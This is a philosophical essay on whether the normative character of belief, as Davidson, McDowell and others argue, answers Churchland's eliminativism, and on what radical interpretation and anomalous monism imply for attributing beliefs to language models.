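# The normativity of belief as a defence against eliminativism, and what it means for AI systems

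## The eliminativist argument and the reply that belief is a normative notion

Eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, is the view that beliefs, desires and similar states do not exist. Its defenders hold that these states belong to a radically false folk theory of the mind, and that a mature neuroscience will not refer to them, just as modern medicine does not refer to demons. The philosopher Paul Churchland gave the view its best-known defence in 1981. One reply, that belief is a normative notion, goes back to the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Donald Davidson, and John McDowell has since developed it. Its proponents argue that to attribute a belief to someone is to place that person in a pattern of reasons, where some thoughts support others and some conflict, and that no discovery about the machinery in the head could show that the pattern is missing. The dispute began over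 human brains but now extends to language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots, whose machinery researchers can inspect far more freely than a brain's.

### Attitudes, folk psychology and the fate of old theories

Philosophers call believing, wanting, hoping and intending propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, which a "that" clause can state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the examples of Galileo's belief that the earth moves and Pia's hope that it will rain. People can have different attitudes towards the same proposition, so Pia's neighbour might fear that it will rain.

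Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and similar states. Suppose a man leaves home with an umbrella under a clear sky. His neighbour finds this odd until she learns that he believes it will rain by noon and wants to arrive at work dry. She can then also predict that he will leave the umbrella at home if he discovers that he read the forecast for the wrong town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* separates three uses of the term: for the capacity to explain and predict behaviour, for a theory in the brain that may underlie that capacity, and for the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people accept. Since the two sides disagree about whether any theory lies behind the practice, it is safest to use the term only for the practice.

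When scientists replace a theory with a better one, the things the old theory posited may survive or vanish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives an example of each. Physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation. They corrected much of what people had thought about light, but nobody concluded that light didn't exist. In a reduction like this, the kinds of one theory turn out to be kinds of a more basic theory, and the first theory survives within the second. In elimination, the old posits are dropped altogether. Physicians dropped demons because nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit. Many cases fall in between, and the philosopher Stephen Stich, once an eliminativist himself, came to doubt that anyone can state how wrong a theory must be before its posits count as unreal.

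Moreover, a category can have no scientific use and still have members. Botanists do not classify plants as weeds, but weeds exist. Scientists might one day stop classifying mental states as beliefs for similar reasons, and that would not show that nobody believes anything.

### Churchland's argument

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued for the stronger conclusion. His case comes to this:

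1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory. It has laws, and words such as "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from their place in those laws.
2. Any empirical theory may be false, and the things it posits may not exist.
3. Folk psychology explains little, has stagnated for some twenty-five centuries, and does not fit the sciences that now explain human behaviour.
4. A theory with that record is a serious candidate for outright displacement, rather than for reduction to a better theory.
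5. So completed neuroscience may displace folk psychology, and beliefs and desires along with it.

Most of the philosophical weight rests on the premise that folk psychology is a theory. Churchland's ground for it is that explanations presuppose laws, at least rough ones. The neighbour's explanation of the umbrella works only if people who want something, and believe that a certain act will secure it, tend to perform the act. He reconstructed several such laws. One of them, in words: anyone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe that q, barring confusion, distraction and the like. Write Bxp for "x believes that p" and Cx for "x is free of confusion, distraction and the like", and the law becomes

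∀x ∀p ∀q [(Bxp ∧ Bx(p → q) ∧ Cx) → Bxq]

Churchland compared psychological laws of this kind to the law of mechanics that any body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. He found them alike in structure, except that the mechanical law relies on a relation between numbers and the psychological laws rely on relations between propositions.

An obvious objection is that people know by introspection that they have beliefs. Churchland replied that if the folk theory shapes how people report their own mental states, their certainty is only as justified as the theory. People in antiquity were equally certain that they could see the sphere of the stars turning each day, though no such sphere exists.

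Churchland supported the third premise by listing failures of folk psychology. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or differences in intelligence, and nothing about how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has particular trouble with learning, which it treats as acquiring and rearranging propositional attitudes. An infant must first learn how to form and handle such attitudes, so that earlier learning must consist in something else. Churchland also saw little progress in the theory's history. People once used it to explain the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. They now apply it only to humans and the higher animals, and use it about as well as Sophocles did. He thought its worst failure was its isolation from the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together in a single account of the human animal, in which belief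 and desire have no visible place.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied that folk psychology's failure to explain sleep shows only that it is incomplete, not that it is false (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects this and other responses). Against the charge of stagnation, defenders say that folk psychology has inspired research programmes in scientific psychology. They also argue that people's success in predicting one another would be hard to explain if there were no beliefs. Eliminativists answer that vitalism and the phlogiston theory of combustion also looked successful until better theories replaced them. The charge of isolation is harder to dismiss, and the normative reply has the most to offer against it.

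Churchland defined eliminativism as including the prediction that neuroscience will displace folk psychology. He conceded that his argument supports only the weaker claim that this possibility deserves to be taken seriously. To illustrate it, he imagined a neuroscience that describes cognition as the movement of complex states, figurative "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions. In this theory, a sentence that a speaker would confidently assert is a one-dimensional projection of such a solid. The sentence carries some information about the state behind it, but the theory's laws apply to the solids, and no state in the theory corresponds to believing that p. He also imagined a more exotic scenario in which people link their brains directly and permanently give up sentences.

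Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, argue that Churchland relies on an unstated assumption. He promised that better psychological theory would bring better social practice, but this requires ordinary speakers to be able to use completed neuroscience in dealing with each other, and nothing guarantees that they could. Relativity, for example, did not stop people from using the language of Newtonian physics. The objection weakens the prediction that people will stop talking about beliefs. It does less damage to the claim that such talk is false, and Churchland himself accepted that people might keep using the old language after neuroscientists had refuted it.

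### The normative reply

The simplest form of the reply starts with the neighbour's explanation of why the man took the umbrella. By citing his belief and desire, she shows that taking it was sensible in his position. His reasons *support* the act, and whether one thing supports another is a question about what a person ought to think or do. Neuroscientists study what happens, so they have no rival answer to that question and cannot replace the neighbour's answer with a better one.

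The reply that belief is a normative notion disputes the eliminativist premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Churchland's own sample law is that anyone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q, barring confusion and the like. Suppose a woman believes that today is Sunday, and that if today is Sunday the shop is shut, yet sets off for the shop expecting to find it open. If the principle is an empirical law, she is an apparent counterexample, and its defender must hope that the clause about confusion covers her case. If it is a norm, she has made a mistake but is not a counterexample, because facts about how people actually reason do not refute a standard for how they should.

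However, a standard alone does not establish that anyone has beliefs, just as there could be rules of chess in a world without players. Davidson filled this gap with what he called the constitutive ideal of rationality, which says that a subject must roughly meet the standard to count as having attitudes at all. McDowell (1998), in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, treats this as a close match for Sellars's "space of reasons", the network of relations in which one thing justifies, supports or conflicts with another. Churchland anticipated this reply and rejected it in the 1981 paper, partly because he thought that logical relations do not make a law normative, any more than arithmetical relations make the gas law normative.

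Eliminativists took from Sellars's 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" the idea that our conception of the mind is a theoretical framework inherited from our culture, though Sellars thought it correct. McDowell takes the space of reasons from the same essay. Davidson, too, in the passage McDowell discusses, describes an interpreter as adjusting "an evolving theory". So the normative reply need not flatly deny that folk psychology is a theory. Its defenders may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in how well they protect belief against eliminativism.

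The eliminativist argument needs only a concept of belief that sets conditions and a world in which nothing comes close to meeting them, so it does not depend on folk psychology being a theory. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle have often denied that it is one, on the ground that people do much else with talk of belief besides explaining and predicting. But cherubs belong to no quasi-scientific theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and that is no reason to think they might exist. Van der Burg and Eardley themselves compare folk psychology to a collection of technologies, and conclude that people might still abandon it, as they abandon technologies.

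McDowell finds in Davidson the view that folk psychology is a theory, or close to one, but that no science can absorb it. Eliminativists can use this as a premise, since they also deny that beliefs reduce to brain states and treat that as a reason to reject beliefs. A defender of belief therefore has to explain why irreducibility doesn't count against beliefs. McDowell's explanation is that we make things intelligible in two ways, by regularities and by reasons, and that the natural sciences matured by confining themselves to regularities. If he is right, we should expect folk psychology to be isolated from the sciences, and the isolation that troubled Churchland is not evidence that it is false.

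Only the claim that folk psychology cannot be false would settle the question. A defender of this claim must mean that no discovery about mechanism could show that nobody has ever believed anything. Particular attributions can still be false. We might say that a man took an umbrella because he believed it would rain, when in fact he took it to return it to a friend. McDowell insists that making sense of people means finding out how things are, which leaves room for error.

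Whether the defender is entitled to that depends on what the concept of belief requires. If it requires only that a subject's words and conduct make rough sense in light of reasons, people evidently satisfy it, and no brain scan could show otherwise. If it also requires inner states of a certain sort, such as distinct causes of behaviour each with its own content, neuroscientists could discover that nobody satisfies it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which of these the concept requires. Philosophers also disagree about the related question of what makes mental states *about* anything. Of 717 respondents in the 2020 survey on PhilPeople's *Grounds of intentionality* page, about 15 per cent accepted or leaned towards an interpretational account, the one closest to Davidson's, and about 35 per cent favoured an account based on causes or biological function.

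### Language models and the two questions about AI

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network consists of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on every connection between units. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer transforms the numbers from the previous layer, and the network then assigns a probability to every possible next token. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights, often over trillions of words, to reduce prediction errors. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining turns it into an assistant by adjusting the weights further, using sample conversations and human rankings of answers. As the model processes a sentence, its units take on values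 called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to identify some property from the activations, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the network, though the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the network. In one experiment, they erased the information about grammatical number, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

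Eliminativists have treated findings about a system's internal structure as evidence about whether it has beliefs. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, which spread each piece of information over many connections, then no distinct inner state stands for any one proposition, and there are no beliefs of the kind that common sense supposes. Such findings can also support the older categories. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports implicit symbolic structure across a wide range of networks and concludes that their success does not justify eliminating symbols from theories of cognition. This argument concerns symbols rather than beliefs, but it also infers whether a category applies from what is inside a system, and the normative reply rejects that kind of inference for beliefs.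 Accounts of belief already disagree about how much internal structure matters. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), many of them would attribute beliefs and desires to language agents, which are AI systems that store their plans and memories in English. A psychofunctionalist, who leaves it to scientific psychology to specify what a belief does, might not, because the internal workings of such systems differ so much from ours.

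Other research relies only on models' behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which concerned whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some requests and used it to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models the predictions ranked the answers correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time; weaker models did much less well. The method assumes that a model is rational enough to become more willing to act on a proposition as its degree of belief in it rises. The attribution could still have failed, and for the weaker models it partly did. Behaviour can therefore evidently count against attributing beliefs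 to a system, whatever one thinks about its internal mechanism.

If a model's internal mechanism has no bearing on whether it has beliefs, then attributing a belief to it may be only a normative verdict, a judgement that its outputs are good enough to treat as a thinker's. Two people could agree on every activation and every word of output and still disagree about whether the model believes what it has written. Someone who accepts McDowell's view of interpretation would hold that one of them may be wrong about the facts, and would need to explain which facts those are.

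## How a radical interpreter assigns beliefs, desires and meanings

To examine what makes a belief attribution correct, Davidson imagined an investigator among people whose language nobody has translated. She has to work out what they believe, want and mean from scratch, a task Davidson called radical interpretation. He once said that all understanding of speech involves it, but, as Ellis notes in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he later treated it as a thought experiment about how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another. Davidson concluded that if the investigator can succeed only by finding her subjects largely rational, then being largely rational is part of having beliefs. The normative reply to eliminativism relies heavily on that conclusion.

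### Working out what "Gavagai" means

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates the procedure with an example from W. V. Quine, Davidson's mentor. A speaker says "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The interpreter doesn't know what the sentence means, but Davidson allows that she can detect that the speaker holds it true. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that she can know this without knowing which truth he takes it to express. After many observations, she finds that speakers hold "Gavagai!" true when they can see a rabbit, and not otherwise.

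She still can't conclude that the sentence is about rabbits. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. If these speakers thought that every rabbit was a ghost, "Gavagai!" might mean that a ghost is near. So she has to fix one of the two unknowns and solve for the other. She assumes that the speaker believes what she would believe in his place, namely that a rabbit is running past. This is the principle of charity at work, and it lets her propose a meaning:

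"Gavagai!", said by a speaker at a time, is true if and only if that speaker can see a rabbit at that time.

Davidson wanted a statement of this form for every sentence of the language. Speakers can produce endlessly many sentences, so the interpreter has to derive the statements from a finite set of rules about words and how they combine. To find the logical words, she assumes that the speaker reasons logically. If he holds a compound sentence true just when he holds both of its parts true, the word that joins them probably means "and".

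The evidence will eventually conflict with her theory. Suppose she has translated "gavagai" as "rabbit", and at dusk a speaker points at a distant tree stump and says "Gavagai!" She could decide that the word covers stumps as well as rabbits, or that he has mistaken the stump for a rabbit. The poor light makes a mistake likely, so she should attribute a false belief and keep her translation. If he still calls the stump "gavagai" at noon with his hand on it, she should change the translation. Either decision affects how she reads his other sentences, so she has to test the whole theory against what he says and does. Davidson thought that the concept of belief is useful here because it accounts for the gap between what a speaker holds true and what is true.

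### Separating belief from desire

Choices are ambiguous in the same way as speech. Davidson treats a choice as the product of how much the agent values the possible outcomes and how likely she thinks they are. Suppose a woman has a book and can exchange it for a raffle ticket that may win her a hamper of food. She doesn't mind which she has. Let getting nothing be worth 0 to her and the book be worth 8. (The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.) Her indifference shows that the ticket is also worth 8 to her, but two explanations fit:

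- She has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8 that she will win a hamper worth 10, and 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- She has a credence of 0.4 that she will win a hamper worth 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, worked out how further choices can separate the two. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, starts from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake. That a certain coin will land heads is a good candidate. The interpreter offers the woman two gambles. One gives her the book if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the other reverses the prizes. She would rather have the book than nothing, yet she is indifferent between the gambles. If c is her credence in heads, then

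8c + 0(1 − c) = 0c + 8(1 − c), so c = 0.5.

The interpreter can now use the coin to measure the woman's desires and decide between the two explanations. She offers the woman a choice between the book and a gamble that pays the hamper on heads and nothing on tails. If the hamper is worth 20, the gamble is worth 10 and the woman will take it. If the hamper is worth 10, the gamble is worth only 5 and the woman will choose the book.

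To get an exact figure, the interpreter builds a scale by halving. Anything the woman likes exactly as much as a coin toss between the book and nothing is worth 4. Anything she likes exactly as much as a toss between that and the book is worth 6, and anything she likes exactly as much as a toss between the 4 and the 6 is worth 5. If she likes the hamper gamble exactly as much as the thing worth 5, the hamper is worth 10. Her credence that the ticket will win is the value of the ticket divided by the value of the hamper, 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

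All this assumes that the woman is coherent. The equation for c treats her credences in heads and tails as adding up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* makes explicit. The method also assumes that she prefers whatever has the higher expected value and that her preferences don't run in a circle. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, describes an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who would therefore pay a penny for each swap, endlessly. No three numbers can represent how much this agent wants A, B and C. If all her preferences were like that, the interpreter's question about the strength of her desires would have no answer. Ramsey later replaced the psychological reading of subjective probability, in the 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, with one that makes it a consistency condition on the theory that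 people act to maximise expected utility.

Davidson adopted the strategy of holding one factor fixed, but he could not use Ramsey's gambles, because an interpreter can offer a speaker "the hamper if heads" only if they already share a language. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, he instead borrowed a theory by Richard Jeffrey that requires only preferences about which propositions are true, and replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand. She observes which sentences the speaker would rather have true. From the pattern of these preferences, she identifies a connective that means "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". She then calculates how strongly the speaker believes and desires each sentence to be true. This tells her which sentences he holds true, and she uses charity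 to work out what they mean.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this procedure brings the original ambiguity back. In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences fix only the products of probability and utility. Suppose Karla finds it desirable that her career will flourish and it will snow in London, and also that her career will flourish and it will snow in Copenhagen. One assignment of probabilities that fits all her preferences may imply that she thinks the London combination is more likely, while another that fits equally well implies that she thinks the Copenhagen combination is. Stronger theories remove the ambiguity but create other problems. Leonard Savage's theory requires preferences about impossible acts, such as an act with the same outcome whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. James Joyce's theory takes as given which of two things a person is more confident of, which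 an interpreter starting from scratch cannot know.

Davidson accepted some indeterminacy. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison does not fit Karla's case, because both scales give the same answer about which of two days was warmer, while the rival interpretations differ on which kind of snow she expects more. Either there is no fact about which she expects more, or behaviour does not settle everything she believes. This is a problem for the view that behaviour picks out a single correct interpretation, but not for the requirement of coherence, since each rival interpretation is coherent.

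### The two sides of charity

For Quine, charity was a maxim for translators. If a foreigner's assertions seem startlingly false, the translator has probably misunderstood the language. He also defended charity on pragmatic grounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a Quinean translator chooses "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" because it makes communication easier. Davidson's principle is stronger. If an interpreter finds no rational pattern in someone's conduct, she has no reason to think she has met a thinker at all, even a remarkably stupid one. This is what Davidson meant by calling the ideal of rationality constitutive, and it is why charity is neither optional nor a rule of thumb that might fail.

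Davidson later divided the principle of charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker's attitudes and actions largely consistent and reasonable, and correspondence requires her to find the speaker largely right about the world. Ludwig shows that the two need separate defences.

The case for coherence begins with the claim that having one belief requires having many others. Nobody believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer without also believing that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that desks are solid. Someone who accepted none of this would lack the concepts that the belief requires. Ludwig then asks us to imagine an agent's outlook becoming gradually more incoherent. There is no sharp point at which the agent stops being an agent, but the more incoherent the outlook becomes, the less sense it makes to speak of beliefs.

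Stephen Stich, following Christopher Cherniak, objected that no particular inferences are compulsory, arguing that we can imagine people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig replies that such people need not be massively inconsistent, so the example fails as an objection. He also doubts that such people are possible. A person who could not see that "it is raining and it is cold" implies "it is raining" would not have the concept of "and", and so could not use it in a harder inference either.

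Correspondence is harder to defend. Davidson needs it because an interpreter identifies what the most basic beliefs are about by looking at what causes them, and this works only if those beliefs are mostly true. He argues that language is by nature a means of communication, so public evidence must be enough to interpret any speaker. Ludwig finds the premise too weak for the conclusion. Language can serve communication as long as speakers with similar beliefs and powers of expression can interpret each other, but Davidson needs any possible speaker to be able to interpret any other in any circumstances. Nothing in the concept of rationality rules out the person Descartes imagined, who reasons perfectly while a demon deceives him about everything around him. An interpreter can still use what she knows about human eyes, ears and interests to guess what people near a rabbit are thinking, but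 that is empirical knowledge of human beings, not a condition on belief as such.

### Making room for irrationality

Davidson's claim allows for irrationality, which he called a "perturbation of reason". Weakness of will is an example. A woman judges that, all things considered, she ought not to smoke another cigarette, but she smokes it anyway. To describe her as weak-willed, we must suppose that she knows what a cigarette is, wants the pleasure of smoking, has weighed it against her health and has reached a judgement. Her desire for pleasure gives her a reason to smoke, but she has no reason to let it outweigh her better judgement. Without this pattern of beliefs, desires and judgements, her arm might still move, but we could not describe the movement as weak-willed.

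Psychologists' experiments raise a larger worry. In a well-known one, subjects see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. The answer is E and 4, but many people choose E and 5. Some psychologists have taken such results to show that irrationality is normal. Ludwig answers that the experimenters can identify the mistake only because they take their subjects to understand the instructions, to want to do the task and to choose cards for that purpose. Most subjects also see the error when someone explains it. The experiments limit how rational a believer has to be, but Davidson never specified a minimum that conflicts with them.

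*Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* (Gibson 2010) presents a harder case for Davidson's principle of charity than the card-turners do. It argues that a mind could contain a module, a separable working part, that is completely irrational. Gibson's model is the Freudian id, which deals with a wish by representing it as fulfilled. Gibson claims only that such a module is scientifically possible, not that Freud was right, but Davidson's principle is supposed to hold for every possible mind. The case is most awkward for Davidson's own account of irrationality, which divides the mind into compartments that are each largely rational. Someone who requires only that the whole person be largely rational can allow for an irrational part, or can deny that its states are beliefs. That denial needs an independent argument, or it merely protects the principle from counterexamples.

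### Lewis's Karl and Dennett's stance

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the interpreter far more to work with. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charge of each particle in his body and his entire physical history. The problem is to derive his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis says outright that he is not asking how anyone could find these things out. He wants to know how the physical facts make it the case that Karl believes what he does, and the all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatising the question. Lewis proposes six constraints on a solution:

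- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and training.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
- *Truthfulness*: he tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of others.
- *Generativity*: his sentences get their meanings from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation*: what he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes.
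- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought that Davidson relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from Karl's conduct and life history, treating speech as one more kind of conduct, and to assign meanings afterwards. He was also less tolerant of indeterminacy than Davidson. If two very different interpretations of Karl satisfied every constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that some constraint was still missing. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it foolhardy to wait for the missing constraint, because they trace the difficulty to the structure of decision theory.

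The difference in starting point also bears on eliminativism. For Lewis, Karl's states count by definition as beliefs and desires only if they more or less fit the commonsense theory of persons. It is an empirical claim, though an extremely well confirmed one, that nearly every human being has such states. The six constraints refer to evidence, movement and speech, not to neurons. But Lewis also held that a mental state is whatever inner state plays the causal role that common sense assigns to it, so on his view a discovery about the inside of Karl's head could matter, whereas Davidson's interpreter never looks there. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore finds Lewis's version the better fit for research on the internal mechanisms of AI systems. He proposes a computational variant that starts from a network's weights, activations, inputs,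 outputs and history. Engineers have something close to the complete facts about a neural network, which nobody will ever have about Karl.

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" requires less than either. To take the stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Ludwig gives the example of predicting where a man's body will be at noon tomorrow, which is hopeless to calculate from physics but easy if you know he intends to meet you for lunch at the faculty club. Dennett holds that any system we can predict richly and reliably in this way has beliefs. He therefore accepted that dogs have beliefs, whereas Davidson restricted thought to creatures with language. Dennett's interpreter assumes rationality because the assumption yields predictions, but Davidson's interpreter has to find it, because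 without it her attributions would describe nothing.

### From what an interpreter must assume to what a believer must be

Ellis accepts almost everything Davidson says about the interpreter but denies that it shows anything about belief in general. Even if nobody can interpret a speaker without finding him rational, it follows only that the speakers we can interpret are rational, not that every believer is. Similarly, a comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but that doesn't mean every chair must. Ellis imagines a philosopher who thinks beliefs are items in a private inner museum. That philosopher could agree with Davidson about every step of the procedure and would regard it as the way outsiders find out what is in the museum.

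To close the gap, Davidson needs a further premise, which Ellis labels (N): for any being that thinks, some possible interpreter with access to all its potential behaviour could find out what it believes. Davidson accepted this, writing that "what we could not interpret is not thought", but Ellis finds his support for it circular. Davidson argues that meaning is public and that belief must be public too, because of its connection with meaning. This argument covers at most creatures that speak. To extend it to all thinkers, he needs his claim that only speakers think. But in arguing for that claim, including from triangulation (two creatures responding to a shared object and to each other), he already treats the interpreter's methods as a guide to what thought is.

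Several philosophers would reject (N). John Searle holds that conscious mental states can exist with no connection to behaviour. Colin McGinn thinks that a person could systematically refuse to let experience shape his beliefs, and that such a person could exist even though nobody could interpret him. Ellis adds the example of a man whose overriding aim is to hide his thoughts, and who would die rather than reveal them. Stokhof, in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, observes that we can catch a perennial liar through his actions, because people do not fully control what their actions reveal. Yet he concedes that a liar who completely separated his words from his other conduct would escape detection. Stokhof's observation therefore shows only that Ellis's man is unlikely, which does not save (N), since it is a premise about all possible thinkers.

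However, these cases do less damage to the requirement of rationality than to (N). Ellis's deceiver is extremely rational, since he fits every word and gesture to one supreme goal. If he is possible, then some thinkers cannot be interpreted, but he is not an example of a thinker who lacks rationality. McGinn's man is a better candidate, since he ignores all his evidence. But if his states count as beliefs rather than daydreams because he draws conclusions from them and acts on them, then he is coherent, and his beliefs merely fail to match the world. He would then be another counterexample to correspondence, the weaker half of charity.

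The best reply to Ellis is to defend coherence without the interpreter, and Ellis allows that there may be independent grounds for it. Ludwig appeals in part to the conditions under which we are *willing* to treat something as an agent, but Ellis can repeat that this concerns attribution. Ludwig's argument about concepts avoids that objection, because a person who sees no connection between a gun and bullets, or between "and" and the simplest inferences that depend on it, lacks the thought in question whether or not anyone is trying to interpret him. So any mind that has beliefs must have a minimum of rational order. Ludwig acknowledges that this argument does not by itself rule out an agent who has many inconsistent beliefs and reasons badly most of the time, so it falls short of Davidson's claim that believers must be *largely* rational.

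## Anomalous monism and what it protects against brain or network findings

Davidson held that a believer must be at least roughly rational, and he concluded that no strict law could connect brain states with beliefs. His 1970 paper *Mental Events* combined this claim with two others to argue that every mental event with a physical cause or effect is itself a physical event. He called the combined view anomalous monism. "Monism" means that mental and physical events are not two separate kinds of thing, and "anomalous" means that mental events fall under no strict law when we describe them as mental. The view gives the normative reply to eliminativism its most exact account of what neuroscientists could not discover.

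### From three principles to one kind of event

Davidson started from three principles:

1. *Interaction*: some mental events cause physical events, or are effects of them. An approaching ship causes a sailor to believe that a ship is approaching, and the sailor's decision to turn the wheel causes the wheel to turn.
2. *Cause and law*: where one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. A strict law has no exceptions and no "other things being equal" clause. It can state probabilities, so long as it leaves out nothing that could affect the outcome.
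3. *Anomalism*: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

These principles look inconsistent. If the sailor's decision causes the wheel to turn, the second principle requires a strict law and the third seems to rule one out. Davidson's answer was to distinguish causes from explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that brings down a bridge. If the explosion was the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse, although no law connects newsworthiness with falling bridges. One event causes another however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions.

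Call the decision m and the turning of the wheel p. Since m caused p, some strict law covers them under some pair of descriptions. By the third principle, that law does not describe m as a decision. Davidson thought that only physics could supply the law, because the mental realm is not a closed system and is affected by outside events such as blows to the head, fevers and approaching ships. So the law is physical and m has a physical description, and for Davidson any event with a physical description is a physical event.

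Philosophers call this a token identity, because it identifies one particular event with another. A type identity would identify a whole kind of mental event, such as deciding to turn a wheel, with a kind of brain event. Earlier identity theorists thought scientists would have to show that pain always accompanies a certain brain state before anyone could say that a given pain *was* a brain state. Davidson needed no such evidence, and his argument works only if there are no strict laws linking kinds of mental event to kinds of brain event.

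Anomalous monism holds that every mental event is physical, although no mental kind is a physical kind. *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* explains how this could be so by comparison with chess. Every rook is a physical object, but it is a rook because of how it moves in the game. Even if all rooks, and nothing else, were small wooden towers, the match would be an accident, since players could start using towers as knights. Davidson preferred an example from logic. A rich enough language can describe each of its own true sentences individually, but the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent language of this sort contains a predicate that applies to all and only its true sentences.

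Davidson warned against pressing that comparison. If only finitely many people ever believe that Beethoven died in Vienna, someone could in principle write down a physical description of each case and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting list would match the belief exactly, but it would not be a law, because nobody could use it to work out whether the next person has the belief.

The first two principles have weaknesses of their own. Davidson at first assumed without argument that causes require strict laws. He later argued that we need laws to distinguish changes in things from changes in how we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws with an "other things being equal" clause would be enough for this. Davidson also weakened his claim that mental events are identical to physical events. In 1999 he wrote that a strict law would describe the forces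 and matter in a whole region of space, much larger than the agent, and claimed only that "some physical description applies to each mental event". On a generous reading, "occurs in the Milky Way" is such a description. An identity that loose does not help anyone locate a decision in a particular circuit.

### The case against strict laws of the mental

Rationality enters the argument only through the third principle. Davidson could easily dismiss strict laws that mention only mental states, since an injury can always prevent the next thought. Psychophysical laws are harder to dismiss because they link mental kinds with physical kinds, and so could include the injury as a condition.

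Davidson's first consideration was holism. Suppose we define believing that there is life on Mars as saying "yes" when asked whether there is. The definition works only if the person understands English, has noticed the question and means "yes" as an answer, and all of these conditions are mental. Each repair introduces another mental condition, apparently without end. But Davidson called this only a hint. Measurement is holistic too. We can call one rod longer than another only if, for rods in general, a is longer than c whenever a is longer than b and b is longer than c. Yet lengths appear in the laws of physics.

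The indeterminacy of interpretation alone does not establish Davidson's principle either, as he granted. Even if two interpretations of a speaker fit all the physical facts, there could be a law for each interpretation linking those facts to the speaker's beliefs. And if the interpretations differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, we could pick one by convention and look for laws that use it.

Davidson put more weight on how interpreters handle evidence. An interpreter revises her attributions as she learns more, always trying to keep the subject reasonable, and a physicist has no comparable duty towards electrons. An experiment described in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) shows how the interpreter's standard affects the data. Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith repeatedly offered people the same pairs of options, disguising the repetition. At first some subjects chose a over b, b over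 c and c over a. These circles gradually disappeared without reward or feedback, and after six sessions everybody was close to perfectly consistent. When the experimenters pooled each person's choices and counted the more frequent choice as the real preference, they found almost no inconsistency even at the start. Davidson concluded that we readily dismiss odd choices as slips to find a rational pattern behind them. That seems right, but it doesn't establish what he needs, because even if we can only identify people's preferences by assuming that they are largely consistent, those preferences might still correspond exactly to something in their brains.

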